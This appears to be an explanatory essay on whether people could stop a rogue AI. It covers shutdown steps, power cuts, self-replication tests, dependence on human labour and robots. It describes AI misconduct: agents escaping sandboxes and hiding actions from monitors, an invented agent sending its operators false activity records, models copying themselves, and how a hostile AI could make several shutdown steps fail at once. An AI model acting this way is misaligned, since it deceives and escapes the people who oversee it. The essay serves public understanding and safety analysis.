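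OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, reached the live internet and found ways to pass messages to one another. The company fixed the faults they had used, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on in production, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

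### Cutting the electricity

If a system's owner can't or won't stop it, somebody else has to. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, asked whether American authorities could do it by cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps:

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
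|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
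| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and network firms | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Power company or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, while sending the firm false records of its activity. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Nothing like this has happened, but they note that agents in tests have already obtained passwords and accounts that their operators did not know about.

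If each of the six steps had a one in five chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail only about once in 15,600 cases. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to make several steps fail together. An agent that falsified its records, for instance, would defeat detection and delay every later step, because nobody would know there was anything to stop.

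Their conclusion is about how the law applies in situations short of a national emergency. They accept that officials facing a threat to civilisation might ignore the legal obstacles. Backup power is also a limited obstacle. It kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid, but diesel generators depend on fuel deliveries. In most cases it would delay a shutdown by hours or days, which matters mainly if the system can use the time to move.

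### Copies on other machines

Switching off one computer does not stop a program that is also running on another. To escape, an AI would have to obtain a copy of its own stored numbers, find or rent a computer, install the copy there and keep it running while people tried to remove it. AISI tests these skills separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that, on a set of 11 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time and two models from summer 2025 more than 60 per cent.

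AISI adds that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because its tests are simplified and a real escape would require a long series of actions that nobody notices. If four stages each had a 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. The models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves and remaining installed. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI had no evidence that models try to copy themselves spontaneously. Models have improved a good deal since these tests.

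More recently, Anthropic tested whether models could spread across poorly secured consumer devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that small models could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while some larger ones completed it in tests that left out some of the security. Anthropic said that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could copy themselves without help by the end of 2026. It expects them to spread slowly, but warns that people would have no central point from which to switch them off.

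Ordinary malicious software already has this property. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, spread to millions of computers, and people were still finding it ten years later. A small AI model on household gadgets might be a worse nuisance than Conficker, because it could adapt to unfamiliar devices, but it would not be very capable. The most capable models need expensive chips that hardly anyone has at home. A stolen copy of one would have to run in a data centre, where somebody owns the chips and charges for their use. For now, therefore, the systems that could hide most easily are also the least capable.

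That protection is only partial. Colgan and colleagues point out that many more buildings could run a copy than could have trained the original. A copy with money could also rent its chips like any other customer.

### A switch that people are reluctant to use

People may leave a system on because they have come to rely on it. In July 2026 two American congressmen, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. One objection is that halting them would do a lot of damage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses built around a model could find their work "disrupted overnight".

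In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. To shut down a widely used AI model, a government might have to cause similar disruption on purpose, based on evidence that experts still disputed. User complaints alone led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. As owners delegate more decisions to AI, switching it off becomes more disruptive, even though the switch still works just as well.

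### Who would repair the power lines?

Suppose that the switch fails. The second part of the hardware argument is that an AI would still need people. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes this case in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*. A rogue AI would start with no workforce, infrastructure or natural resources. Few if any robots, he wrote, had the dexterity to mend overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Blair Fix had the same dependence in mind when he put the existential risk at zero. The argument can be set out like this:

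1. An AI's computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs.
2. People do most of this work, and machines could not take over from them.
3. An AI with a long-term goal has to keep running in order to achieve it.
4. Therefore such an AI would not destroy the people who keep it running.

The third premise is also the basis of Russell's case against relying on an off switch. If an AI would resist being switched off because it could not achieve its goal while off, it should also avoid killing the engineers at its power station. Anyone who accepts Russell's reasoning about the switch has to take this argument seriously.

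A reader pointed Lee to Karnofsky's post about vast numbers of AI copies, and Lee replied by imagining an AI that tries to build a robot army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most rich countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If it moved to an uninhabited island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee accepts that a superintelligence might think of something he hasn't. But these obstacles are real, and greater intelligence wouldn't reduce most of them.

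Another reader answered that people already follow instructions from software. Staff in an automated warehouse pack whatever items the system lists and send them to whatever address is on the label. Lee thought this was a good example but could not see how software could go from misdirecting parcels to controlling the world.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument applies only to an AI that plans for the long term and understands what it depends on. An AI with a short-term aim or mistaken beliefs (the agents that attacked Hugging Face had both) could do enormous harm and then stop working along with everything else. The argument also doesn't cover a person who uses AI to make a virus.

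The argument is also about whether people would survive, not whether they would stay in control. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2023 article by the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors, which says people are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". People depend on plants but still decide which forests to cut down and where to grow wheat. An AI could keep people at work by paying them, deceiving them or threatening them. Workers whom nobody can replace have power over their masters only if they can act together. In the 1780s the planters of Saint-Domingue, a French colony in the Caribbean, held about nine-tenths of the population in slavery and depended on them completely. The enslaved people did not win their freedom until after they rebelled in 1791, and they founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804.

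### Waiting, and running without repairs

An AI might also cooperate until it no longer needed people. A program does not age, so it loses little by waiting. But developers now replace their models every few months, so a model with secret plans would have to act before it was replaced or count on its successors to share its aims. The longer it waited, the more chances people would have to discover its plans.

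How long an AI could manage without people depends on what it needs them for. Making advanced chips takes something close to the whole modern economy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and the suppliers' workers need food, roads and doctors.

Keeping existing chips running is much easier. Meta reported in 2024 that faults interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. Chip problems caused about 250 of them. Even if each of those had destroyed a chip, the system would have lost only about a tenth of its chips in a year. Power and cooling would probably fail first. A national grid needs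 constant attention, but a small data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years, gradually losing capacity, if nothing vital broke.

So an AI that wiped out its workforce might keep running for longer than the few days that Fix's example of ChatGPT suggests. It would have a limited time to replace the workers with machines, and its chances of doing so would depend on the robots that already existed.

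### Robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use worldwide at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. That was roughly one for every 800 people in the world's workforce. Most of them are arms fixed to a factory floor that repeat the same welding, lifting or painting task all day, so they could not go to a broken pylon and repair it.

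General-purpose robots are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Their abilities without a human operator are still modest. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, researchers entered programs that controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winner scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. A simulated kitchen is also easier than a real one in some ways, because nothing wears out. The software has improved since then, and might improve quickly if AI systems worked on it, but even perfect software would need robots to run on.

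If robot shipments doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2037, or in 2033 if they tripled every year. A hundred million is an arbitrary threshold, equal to about 3 per cent of the human workforce, though robots could work day and night. Doubling every year is very fast for heavy manufacturing. American factories did it in the Second World War, when annual production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, with the whole country supporting the effort. Amdahl's law applies here too, because even if an AI designed a perfect robot in a second, factories would still need time to build the robots.

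These calculations suggest that the dependence argument holds for the next few years, but they are little evidence about the 2040s. Companies are also building robots as fast as they can because customers want them, whereas the calculations are based on the assumption that people would have to build them against their own interests.

### Chips and power in short supply

An AI that wanted to expand would also have to compete for scarce supplies. Memory chips ran short in late 2025 as AI companies bought them up, and buyers often wait years for large gas turbines and transformers. According to an April 2026 Atlantic article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI has announced plans for data centres that need more than 30 gigawatts, more than New England has ever used at one time.

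Shortages on this scale slow everyone down, including an AI with plenty of money. They also make large projects conspicuous, since nobody can secretly order several gigawatts of generating equipment. But they don't stop anyone from using chips that are already installed. They can even make data centres harder to shut down, because companies that can't get enough electricity from the grid build power plants next to their data centres, which can then keep running when the grid is disconnected. Scarce chips are also very profitable, which gives their owners another reason to leave them on.

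### Signs that the protection is weakening

Several observations would show that people were losing the advantage of holding the hardware:

- An AI system copies itself to outside computers under realistic security, or tries to when nobody has asked it to.
- Agents act without permission for longer and longer before anyone notices.
- A company or government decides that a system should be off, but keeps it on because too much depends on it.
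- Robots repair power lines, servers and one another with nobody on site.
- A data centre with its own power supply runs for months without a person going in.

The second is the most immediate concern. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers commonly have one AI check another by reading its actions and written reasoning, but this works less well if the reasoning leaves out what matters.

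Robots should be easier to keep track of. One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots that are dexterous enough to maintain computers and power lines, so that the machines would still depend on people. Another thought it would be enough to require an operator on site and forbid control over the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors can check for capable hands more easily than for a wireless connection. A ban would be very expensive, and it would fail if one large country refused to join. Lee's own, less drastic advice is to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, though he admits that people may not have the discipline to do it.
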